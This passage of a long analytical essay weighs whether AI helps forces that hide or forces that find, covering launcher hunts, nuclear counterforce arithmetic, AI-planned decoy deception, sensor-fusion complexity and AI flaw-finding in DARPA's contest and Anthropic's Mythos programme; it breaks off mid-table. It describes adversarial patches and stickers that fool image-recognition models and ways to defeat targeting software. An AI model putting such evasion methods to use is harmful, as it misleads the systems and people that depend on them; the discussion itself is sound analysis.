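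Wide adoption doesn't prove that Maven is good at finding targets. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* mentions a promised cut in decision times from hours to minutes, not a measured one. The exercises in which a small team with AI matched the far larger targeting staff of 2003 are better evidence, though they covered targeting work as a whole and not the search for hidden vehicles.

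The most useful test figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. One targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's software was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so the software is probably more accurate now. But bad weather is still likely to reduce its accuracy, and launcher crews can wait for bad weather, as the Iraqis did. In the example above, a 30% recognition rate would cut the chance of a timely strike from 33% to 10%, giving a launcher a 35% chance of surviving ten launches.

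### Iran's surviving launchers

The war with Iran is the largest hunt for mobile launchers since 1991, and it began just after Fogleman's quarter-century had ended. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that in May 2026, after the first 39 days of heavy fighting, American intelligence agencies believed Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers. *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump's Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026) puts the share at about 75%. So Iran's launches probably fell sharply early in the war because it was holding launchers back or couldn't get them out, not because bombing had destroyed most of them.

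A shortage of suitable weapons caused much of what looks like another failure to find missiles. The Americans knew where many of Iran's underground missile sites were. But they had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they often tried to seal the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. By May Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities.

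The launchers were also hard to find. secretaryrofdefenserock points out that Iran is large and mountainous, and that the United States had too few Reaper surveillance drones to watch more than a small part of it. The essay concludes that aircraft cannot reliably destroy mobile launchers and that another two months of bombing would have changed little. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because nobody outside the government knows how many of the strikes were aimed at launchers in the open. The essay also concedes that the Americans and Israelis may have put little effort into hunting them.

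### Brigades, ships and submarines

A single truck is among the hardest things to find on land. If a satellite pass has a 5% chance of spotting any one vehicle, it will miss a lone launcher 95% of the time, but it has a more than 99% chance of spotting at least one vehicle in a group of 100. One sighting often leads to the others, because military units travel together, talk by radio and need fuel deliveries.

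The result also depends on how many vehicles the hider can lose, since finders could destroy most of them and still fail. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of routes through Laos. Rosenau cites an estimate that those forces needed as few as 15 trucks a day. American aircraft flew up to 450 sorties a day against the trail, but he considers it almost certain that at least 15 trucks got past them.

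Hiding is hardest in space. A satellite has nothing to hide behind, and its path is predictable unless it burns some of its limited fuel to change course. An aircraft also stands out against an empty sky, but stealth helps. The range at which radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects radar waves, so a design that reflects one ten-thousandth as much cuts the range to a tenth. AI could win back some of that range by combining weak signals from several radars.

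A mobile missile launcher has much more cover on land than a warship has at sea, and thousands of civilian vehicles resemble it. A warship has no forests or tunnels to hide in, and few other ships look like an aircraft carrier, so it relies on the size of the ocean for protection. At 30 knots, a ship can be anywhere within an area of about 9,700 square kilometres an hour after the last sighting, so finding it requires frequent satellite passes.

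Submarines are the hardest of all to find. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can detect a faint pattern in recordings from many underwater microphones, but only if some of the microphones are close enough to record it. A submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 155,000 square kilometres a day after its last detection.

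### Nuclear launchers and submarines

Several nuclear powers put missiles on trucks or submarines so that some will survive a surprise attack and can strike back. If an enemy could find them all, it might destroy a country's arsenal before the country could use it. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that this was becoming easier. Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them in concrete silos, hiding them or building many of them. In Lieber and Press's view, more accurate missiles had made hardening less effective, and better sensors were doing the same to hiding. The improvements in sensing they listed were more types of sensor platform, a wider range of signals, longer periods of observation, sharper images and faster transmission. They also warned that cutting arsenals would leave an attacker fewer targets to find.

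In 2001 Press had already explained why aircraft in the Gulf War struggled against vehicles that sat still and gave off little heat, noise or radio traffic.

A nuclear attacker also doesn't need to know exactly where a launcher is. If one warhead wrecks trucks within 5 km, five warheads can cover the 200 square kilometres that a launcher can reach in ten minutes. Covering the 5,000 square kilometres that it can reach in 50 minutes would take more than 60 warheads. Faster processing could therefore make an attack on mobile launchers practical even without precise tracking.

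In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, published in a personal newsletter, pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest to carry out. Most weapons would be in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons at locations the attacker already knew, and only a few submarines at sea would be hidden.

The biggest obstacle is that a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each of *N* hidden launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is pᴺ. With 50 launchers and a 99% chance against each, the attacker destroys them all 61% of the time. At 95%, the chance drops to 8%, and on average two or three launchers survive, each of which could destroy a city. But the attempts may not be independent. Breaking into the enemy's command network might let an attacker locate every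 launcher at once, and misunderstanding how the enemy hides might cause an attacker to miss dozens.

Submarines make the attacker's odds worse, because a single one can carry dozens of warheads. The defender can also keep more of them at sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons when tension rises. AI is therefore a more serious threat to a country with a few truck-mounted missiles and no submarines on patrol than to the United States or Russia. But a government that believes, even wrongly, that its launchers are exposed may scatter them early in a crisis or plan to fire before it loses them, and either could start a war.

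### What finders need

Finders need enough sensors to watch a large area almost continuously. NATO is trying to get closer to this with a shared programme for surveillance from space, which reached its first operational stage in December 2025, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*. The sensors also need communications that keep working under attack. If an enemy jams a drone's data link for half an hour, a Scud crew like Iraq's has enough time to set up and fire, even if the drone saw everything.

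The right weapon must also be within reach. In the example above, an aircraft that needs 30 minutes to arrive is too late, even if the software takes no time. In Iran the aircraft could reach the missile sites but often lacked a bomb that could destroy them.

The last requirement is that the target moves or transmits, and the hider often decides whether it does. Iraqi crews avoided transmitting, but they had to keep driving out and firing to put pressure on Israel. A launcher that stays in a tunnel gives finders far less to detect, and it can still threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz even if it doesn't fire for weeks.

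## Machines for deception: the proposal to use AI to hide forces

A launcher that stays in a tunnel is hard to destroy, but its crew can't fire it from there. Deception gives the crew a way to bring it out, because the enemy may attack something else. In 2019, Geist and Blumenthal proposed fog-of-war machines that would plan such deceptions automatically. The RAND report's case for hiders builds on this idea.

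Geist and Blumenthal asked why deception doesn't already dominate warfare, since a deceiver knows the truth and can count on the enemy to look for clues. Their two main reasons were that planners had improvised their deceptions and that commanders disliked diverting troops and equipment to tricks that might fail. Machine learning could remedy the first problem. In a *generative adversarial network*, one program produces fakes while a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. Developers had used the method to make photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal expected it to produce convincing sensor signatures of military targets too.

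Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) applied the idea to nuclear war. Insight Turkey's review of the book lists the parts of a deception machine: generated images, fake radio intercepts, physical objects that fool image-recognition software, and false data fed to the enemy in real time. A state using such a machine tries to blind the enemy's computer instead of building one that sees everything. Geist called this strategy "Anti-WOPR", after the war-planning computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

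The 2026 RAND report extended the idea from nuclear strategy to war in general. ScienceBlog compares the RAND version to battle-management software for deception. The system would run continuously, using whatever decoys, transmitters and vehicles an army has to maximise the enemy's confusion.

### What planners did by hand in 1944

People did much of this work by hand in Operation Fortitude, the best-known deception of the Second World War. The Allies could not hide the army gathering in southern England, so they misled Germany about where it would land. They planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest.

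The Allies invented an army group in south-east England and gave it a real commander, General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. Workers put dummy landing craft in harbours, and radio operators sent messages between divisions that didn't exist. German spies under British control sent reports that supported the story. The most important, Juan Pujol (codenamed Garbo), had invented a network of 27 sub-agents.

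Garbo also told the truth when it was safe. His warning about the invasion, sent in the early hours of 6 June, came too late for the Germans to use but made him more credible. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion. British codebreakers were reading German messages, so the planners could see which stories the enemy believed. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings.

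The British planners had an advantage that others may lack, because the Germans already thought Calais was the most likely target, and it is easier to confirm a belief than to change one. Their work was also amateurish by later standards. Geist and Blumenthal quote a description of the planners as behaving like "college students perpetrating a hoax".

### What the software would do

Suppose an army wants to protect one missile launcher with nine robot trucks that carry decoys. A fog-of-war machine would start with a model of its own side. The army can photograph its launcher from above, measure its heat and radar reflection, and record its radio traffic. It can then test each decoy with the same sensors and fix whatever would reveal it as a decoy. The enemy can't make the same comparison, because it has only scattered and possibly false readings of the real launcher.

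The software would then decide where the ten vehicles should go and what each should transmit. A decoy is more convincing if a fuel truck visits it and a nearby radio sends the right kind of message. In 1944 a staff had to invent all these details and keep them consistent. Software could check thousands of combinations for contradictions, such as a unit reporting from two places at once.

A crew can also lower its risk of being seen by working between satellite passes. If a satellite passes every 60 minutes and the crew needs 30 minutes to set up and fire, a crew that starts at a random moment has a 50% chance of being in the open during a pass, while one that starts just after a pass finishes before the next. This doesn't work if passes are only 20 minutes apart, because every 30-minute window then contains at least one, or if a drone stays overhead.

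The software would sometimes reveal a real unit, because an enemy that finds only decoys will grow suspicious. It might let a real truck be seen where its discovery does little harm, much as Garbo gave the Germans a true warning too late for them to use it.

The last task is to watch how the enemy reacts. If reconnaissance drones keep returning to three of the nine decoys, the software can move the six they ignore or change their signals. Tracking the enemy's reactions requires good intelligence, which the Allies had in 1944 and many armies lack, and an enemy that knows it is being watched can pretend to be fooled.

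### One launcher and nine decoys

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much decoys help. Let *s* be the probability that a sensor flags the real launcher, *f* the probability that it flags any one decoy, and *n* the number of decoys. Then:

chance that a flagged object is real = s / (s + nf)

If there are nine decoys for every launcher, and the sensor flags 90% of launchers and 20% of decoys, the chance that a flagged object is a launcher is 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.2), or one in three. The last column of the table assumes that the finder fires one weapon at every flagged object and never misses.

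| Launchers flagged (s) | Decoys flagged (f) | Chance that a flagged object is real | Weapons fired per launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 3 |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 9 |
| 99% | 1% | 92% | 1.1 |

In the middle row, the decoys are so good that the sensor is nearly useless. Each object had a 10% chance of being the launcher before the scan, and a flag raises that only to 11%. In the bottom row, the decoys are almost worthless. The hider would need 198 of them instead of nine to bring the chance that a flagged object is the launcher back down to one in three, so adding more decoys is a poor substitute for making them resemble the launcher.

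Finders can also combine sensors. Each additional sensor that flags an object multiplies the odds that it is real by s/f. With the figures in the top row, that factor is 4.5, so a second flag raises the chance from 33% to 69% and a third to 91%. Against the better decoys the factor is only 1.125, and the finder would need 19 flags before the object was more likely to be real than fake.

This calculation holds only if the sensors make independent mistakes. A plywood launcher may fool every camera, so a second camera adds little, but a radar may still expose it. Hiders therefore need decoys that imitate heat, radar reflection and radio signals as well as shape, and such decoys are more expensive.

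### Misleading the enemy or only confusing it

Fortitude was *misleading* deception, which gives the enemy one clear but wrong answer. *Ambiguity-increasing* deception leaves the enemy with several answers that seem about equally likely. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that an army might arrange decoys, false signals and real equipment into patterns that make no sense to people or machines. Insight Turkey describes a related idea in Geist's book, "engineered multistability", in which every sensor reading supports several contradictory conclusions.

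The two kinds differ most when the enemy learns about the plan. Suppose the hider covers its launcher with netting, so that the sensor flags it only 30% of the time, and builds decoys that the sensor flags 80% of the time. A flagged object then has a 4% chance of being a real launcher. A finder that still trusts the old rates of 90% for launchers and 20% for decoys believes the chance is 33% and attacks the decoys.

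But if the finder discovers the true figures, the misleading plan backfires, because the finder can attack the objects that the sensor didn't flag. Each of those has a 28% chance of being real, nearly three times the chance of a random pick. If the sensor instead flags the launcher and the decoys equally often, every object has a 10% chance of being real, whether or not the finder knows the plan.

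Ambiguity has drawbacks for the hider too, because it may not produce the reaction the hider wants. Fortitude kept German divisions in a particular place, but an enemy that is merely confused might wait, spread its forces out or attack everything. Geist and Blumenthal also expect governments to feel less secure when they know they are missing something. Even a sincere offer to open a base to inspectors would look like a possible trick.

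### The claim that sensor fusion is NP-hard

More computing power may not be enough for finders to beat these tricks. According to ScienceBlog, RAND argues that combining data from many sensors is *NP-hard*, so no amount of processing power guarantees a solution in time to be useful. The term comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

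The argument relies on results about *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of uncertain facts with arrows showing which facts affect which others. For example, whether a truck is a launcher affects its radar shape and its heat reading, and the weather also affects the heat reading. *Inference* means calculating the probability of one fact, such as "this truck is a launcher", from the available readings.

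The obvious method is to add up the probabilities of every possible combination of facts. With 300 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid listing them all, but *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains why they can't always succeed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. A Bayesian network can represent any puzzle that asks whether some set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even finding an approximate answer is NP-hard in general.

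Matching reports from different sensors poses a similar problem. If two radars each see ten vehicles, the finder has to work out which blips on the two screens are the same vehicle. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) notes that fast methods exist for matching two sets of observations, but the problem becomes NP-hard with three or more.

Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, explains that more data rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also increases the computation required, possibly faster than an army can add computers. The calculation could then take too long to help the army find a launcher.

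### How hard the typical case is

These theorems are correct, but they establish only that no fast method works for every network. The networks in a real battle could be easier than the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, a route-planning puzzle, is also NP-hard, yet according to the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, programs have found the shortest possible route through as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1.9 million cities, they had come within 0.05% of the best possible length by 2007.

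Inference also has easy cases. According to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012), when a network branches like a tree, the work of inference grows only in proportion to the network's size. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that approximate inference is also fast when none of the network's conditional probabilities is very close to zero. Real sensors make plenty of mistakes, so many of the probabilities in a military network are moderate. But a truck can't be in two places at once, and firm rules like that create probabilities of zero, which can make inference hard again.

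One way to approximate the answer is simulation, in which the computer generates thousands of random versions of the battlefield that fit the evidence and counts how often the truck is a launcher. With 10,000 independent versions, the typical error is no more than half a percentage point. Dagum and Horvitz (2013), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, found that extra evidence can make such methods faster, because it settles facts that the computer would otherwise have to guess. This finding and Lin's account can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A second reading of a truck already in the model settles something about that truck, whereas a new sensor that detects 500 more objects makes the model larger.

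Practical tracking programs also avoid the worst growth in computation. *A Scalable Algorithm for Tracking an Unknown Number of Targets* (Meyer, Braca and colleagues, 2016) describes an approximate method whose computation doubles when the number of sensors doubles and quadruples when the number of targets doubles. An army could handle that growth by buying more computers.

In war, unlike in route planning, an opponent can deliberately make the problem harder. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from software. A popular method of sorting lists is usually fast, but someone who controls the list can force it to be slow. A hider might similarly try to create patterns that defeat the finder's program. To do this, the hider would need to know the program in detail and control much of what the sensors record. The finder could also set a time limit and use the best answer the program had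 found by then.

NP-hardness by itself is a weak reason to expect hiders to win. A more realistic danger for the finder is that its program gives a quick, confident and wrong answer. Lin notes that approximation depends on assumptions about the problem and can fail badly if these are false. Geist and Blumenthal similarly expect hiders to exploit errors in the finder's approximations. That is a good argument for deception, but it depends on flaws in particular programs, which better AI might correct.

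### What no computer can supply

The argument from missing data is much stronger. If a launcher and nine decoys produce exactly the same readings, each object has a 10% chance of being the launcher. Neither a faster computer nor a superintelligent one can improve on those odds, because nothing in the readings distinguishes the ten objects.

Lin describes a related problem with unreliable data. A finder needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and the reports can't fully supply one, since any of them may be false. Predictions also have limits. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible at any level of intelligence. A finder could not know months ahead which nights would be cloudy enough for a launcher to move unseen.

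But the finder can collect better data. It might send a drone close enough to photograph the tyre tracks, since a plywood launcher weighs much less than a real one. It might watch for a week to see which vehicles the crews maintain. The limit applies to what anyone can conclude from a given set of readings, so the hider has to keep the finder from collecting more. That is difficult when the finder controls the air.

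### Decoys in recent wars

Simple decoys have worked without any AI. In Iraq in 1991, coalition pilots mistook decoys, among other objects, for Scud launchers. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In August of that year, Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, though Ukraine had reason to advertise its decoys.

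Russia mixes cheap, unarmed decoy drones into its Shahed raids so that Ukrainian crews waste ammunition and attention on them. AP reported in late 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine. A defender that can't tell decoys from armed drones has to treat every decoy as a weapon.

At sea, false signals can replace physical decoys. The Strategy Bridge describes "phantom ships", whose positions in public tracking data are false. A satellite photograph of empty water exposes the trick, so it works best where nobody is checking.

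*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which an attacker secretly inserts fake, AI-generated satellite images into an opponent's intelligence files. The opponent then underestimates the force in one area and suffers heavy losses there. The attacker would first have to break into the opponent's network.

### Tests of fooling image recognition

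Researchers have fooled image-recognition software many times. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium designed a colourful pattern to hide people from a widely used detection program. They set the program so that it found everyone in the unaltered test pictures. When they added the pattern to the pictures, the program found only about 26% of the people. When they added a patch of random noise instead, it still found 87%.

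In a 2018 study, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their software misread the sign in about 85% of the video frames. The researchers had full access to the software they were trying to fool, but an army would rarely have that access to an enemy's secret software.

In a DARPA test, US Marines fooled an AI system without such access. Engineers spent six days training a robot's camera to recognise approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed Marines who moved or looked different.

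Such tricks may not work for long. Engineers could add somersaulting Marines to the training data, and image recognition has improved a great deal since these tests. Stickers also don't affect radar. The results show that a hider can evade a particular program, which may be enough for one raid but not for a long campaign. They also cover only parts of a fog-of-war machine, because no army has publicly demonstrated a complete one.

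### What decoys cost, and what they save

Carl von Clausewitz, the 19th-century Prussian theorist, warned against using large forces for long merely to create an illusion. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* quotes his concern that the troops might achieve nothing and be missing when their commander needed them. Robots weaken this objection because a decoy no longer has to tie up soldiers. But a robot truck that can drive, give off heat and imitate a launcher's radio still costs money that could buy another launcher.

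The value of decoys depends on the price of the weapons the enemy fires at them. An enemy that cannot tell one real target from nine decoys, and attacks them one at a time, needs 5.5 shots on average to hit the real one, 4.5 more than it would without decoys. If each decoy costs $50,000, the nine cost $450,000. They waste an average of $4.5 million if the enemy fires missiles at $1 million each, but only $1,800 if it uses FPV drones at $400 each.

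Cheap, accurate weapons therefore make decoys a worse investment wherever those weapons can reach, which partly offsets the advantage AI gives to hiders. Decoys may still be worthwhile, even against cheap drones, if the launcher can fire and leave while the enemy is attacking the wrong trucks.

### Leaks and confusion on one's own side

Enemies can also learn about the plan, and Geist and Blumenthal accept that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. A fog-of-war machine would add a new risk because its software needs the location of every real unit, so anyone who stole its data could locate the whole army. Running a separate copy for each region could reduce the damage, but would make it harder to keep the deception consistent across regions. Ambiguity-increasing plans can still work if the enemy learns the general method, as the netting example shows, but not if it learns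 the launcher's position.

False signals can mislead friendly units as well. A supply convoy might drive to a battalion that doesn't exist, or an air-defence crew might use its last interceptor to protect a plywood decoy. Ukrainian jammers already interfere with Ukrainian drones, and a constant stream of fake radio traffic could cause similar trouble. Encrypted labels could tell friendly forces which units are real, but the risk of a leak grows with each headquarters that can read them.

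### The finder's own AI

Finders will use AI to recognise deception too. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an early attempt. The software estimated what the enemy would give up to attempt each deception and what it would gain if the deception worked. In simulated battles, the team playing the enemy tried nine feints. The software identified four and a human staff identified three, a difference too small to mean much. The test was also easier than a real battle because the enemy had no hidden forces.

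Much better software is now available, but it still needs examples to learn from. Geist and Blumenthal point out that programs for detecting fakes need information about what real objects look like, and that a hider can mix false signals into its genuine traffic from the start. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study of British defence, adds that military operations often take place in new settings with very little training data.

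Each side therefore has information that the other lacks. The hider knows its own equipment and, as Lin notes, can test countermeasures in a simulator before a war. The finder knows its own sensors and programs, and can keep the best ones secret until the fighting starts. The hider probably has the advantage at first, when the finder has seen few real examples. That advantage should shrink as the finder captures decoys and learns from each wasted missile, unless the hider keeps changing its decoys.

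Large targets are also harder to imitate. An army can build a convincing copy of a truck, but a convincing decoy of an aircraft carrier would have to be enormous and move at 30 knots. RAND's claim that AI favours hiders is most plausible for small vehicles on land, among civilian traffic and under contested skies.

### Who answers when a deceived enemy kills civilians

The law of armed conflict generally allows deception, such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. It forbids some kinds, including pretending to be a medical unit to kill an enemy who trusts the disguise.

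A harder problem arises when a ruse leads the enemy to hit civilians. Suppose false signals convince an enemy that a launcher is parked beside a block of flats, and it bombs the flats. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, formerly the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, examines who would be responsible.

Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, an expert guide to the law of armed conflict, anyone who takes control of an enemy's weapon becomes responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. A hacker who steers an enemy missile into a hospital has clearly broken the law. If both sides are fighting for control of the missile and it crashes into houses, the manual accepts that it may be impossible to assign responsibility.

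False signals give the deceiver much less control, since the enemy still chooses the target and fires. Corn considers it much harder to treat sending them as an attack by the deceiver. Doing so could also weaken the duty of the side that fires to check its targets, because it could blame any mistake on enemy trickery. But according to Corn, the manual suggests that a party may have to take precautions if it can foresee that its interference will hurt civilians.

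Decoys could endanger civilians long before AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches, and those troops could have endangered residents. AI changes the number of such decisions and who makes them. An AI planner that only maximised the enemy's confusion might put decoys beside houses, because forces often hide real launchers there. Its designers could forbid that, but they would have to choose a minimum distance from houses themselves, because the law doesn't specify one.

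## Finding and fixing software flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the case for the defender

In cyber conflict, attackers and defenders both search for hidden flaws in the defender's software. Whoever finds a flaw first can act on it: an attacker can write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to break in, and a defender can write a *patch*, a change that removes it. The RAND report predicts that AI will help defenders in the long run by removing most flaws before anyone installs the software. AI systems found large numbers of flaws in 2025 and 2026, but people have been much slower to repair them.

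### Why attackers usually have the edge

An expert interviewed in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) expects AI to help attackers first, because they need only one flaw. For example, suppose a military network runs 200 programs, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. The chance that all 200 are safe is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so the attacker has an 87% chance of getting in.

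The same calculation shows why RAND is hopeful. If better tools raise each program's chance of being safe to 99.9%, the chance that all 200 are safe rises to 82%. According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects this improvement to come more from better code than from better firewalls, although AI security tools would themselves become targets.

Attackers have other advantages too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that they choose whom to strike, when and why, while defenders face more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that attacks could become far more numerous once AI replaces skilled hackers.

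But an attacker often needs more than one flaw. A defender decides how to lay out a network and can watch what happens inside it. If an intruder has to get past three separate barriers and has a 50% chance at each, only one attempt in eight succeeds. Scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus, and cyberattacks have played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

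### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether software could do the defender's work without human help. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers planted flaws in real programs written in the programming languages C and Java.

Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took part, explains that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted, and the rules prohibited human help. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, which made false alarms less useful.

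Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in Las Vegas in August 2025. Team Atlanta, which included engineers from Georgia Tech and Samsung Research, won the first prize of $4 million, and Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the final as the largest-scale evaluation of autonomous flaw-finding. The table combines the seven teams' results, mostly from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

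| Measure | Result in the final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Code analysed | 54 million lines |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Total cost of computing and language models | $359,000 |
| Average cost of a successful task | about $152 |

Sources disagree on how many flaws the organisers planted. The presentation gives 70, which means the teams found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA's results page gives rates of 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest, reports 63 challenges. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%, so both rates at least doubled on either count.

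The $152 figure understates the cost of the work because it counts each team's successful submissions separately, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The teams found 72 different flaws, planted and real, so the total cost was about $5,000 per flaw. That is still within the range companies pay outside researchers for reporting a flaw, from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

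The 18 real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody chose them to suit a contest. Six were in C programs and 12 in Java programs, but all 11 patches were for Java. The lack of C patches matters for armed forces because much of the software in vehicles and weapons uses C.

DARPA released four of the seven systems immediately and promised the other three within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for work on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found another 83 flaws by March 2026.

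### A model too risky to release

A month later, a single model produced far larger numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

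Anthropic instead gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148.

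Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected flaws by late May. Experts checked 1,752 of those that Mythos had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos was better at this than other models and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Two maintainers of open-source projects have since described very different results.

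Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) says the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports and spotted no false alarms.

The same tool could produce both results, because curl may have had fewer flaws to find. When a program has few flaws left, a larger share of the warnings will be false, just as a larger share of flagged trucks are decoys when real launchers are rare.

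### Finding is faster than fixing

Repairs have lagged far behind discovery. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

By 2 November the number of suspected flaws had risen to 37,966, an increase of about 90 a day since May. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public list by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 confirmed flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, about 4%, and only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September.

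The list leaves out many repairs, since Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the list's total. Companies that repair their own code have also moved faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Staff numbers explain much of the difference. More than 100 developers spent about two months fixing Firefox's flaws. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and his policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours. Meeting that deadline for all 372 flaws would have meant fixing one every four minutes.

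AI can also write the repairs. Anthropic's free scanner sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). But a study co-written by Keith Hoodlet found that about half of AI-written patches fail, as he discussed in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Someone still has to test each patch, and a maintainer who trusts a bad one may stop looking for a flaw that is still there.

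### How the density of flaws changes the odds

A program with 10 million lines of code and three flaws per 10,000 lines contains 3,000 flaws. If AI tools cut the density to three per 100,000 lines, it would contain 300.

The higher density is realistic. Radare2 has just over a million lines, so the 372 reports mean that Mythos found up to 3.7 flaws per 10,000 lines, after the maintainer had fixed everything that an OpenAI tool had found. At three per 10,000, the 54 million lines in DARPA's final would have contained about 16,000 real flaws, of which the teams found 18. Either that code had far fewer flaws per line, or the systems of 2025 missed nearly all of its flaws.

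Let *N* be the total number of flaws, *D* the number the defender finds and fixes, and *A* the number the attacker finds. If both search at random, then:

chance that the defender has fixed any one of the attacker's flaws = D / N

flaws the attacker can still use, on average = A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens if the defender fixes 270 flaws and the attacker finds five.

| Density | Total flaws (N) | Chance that the defender has fixed a given flaw | Usable flaws left, on average | Chance that the attacker has none left |
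|---|---|---|---|---|
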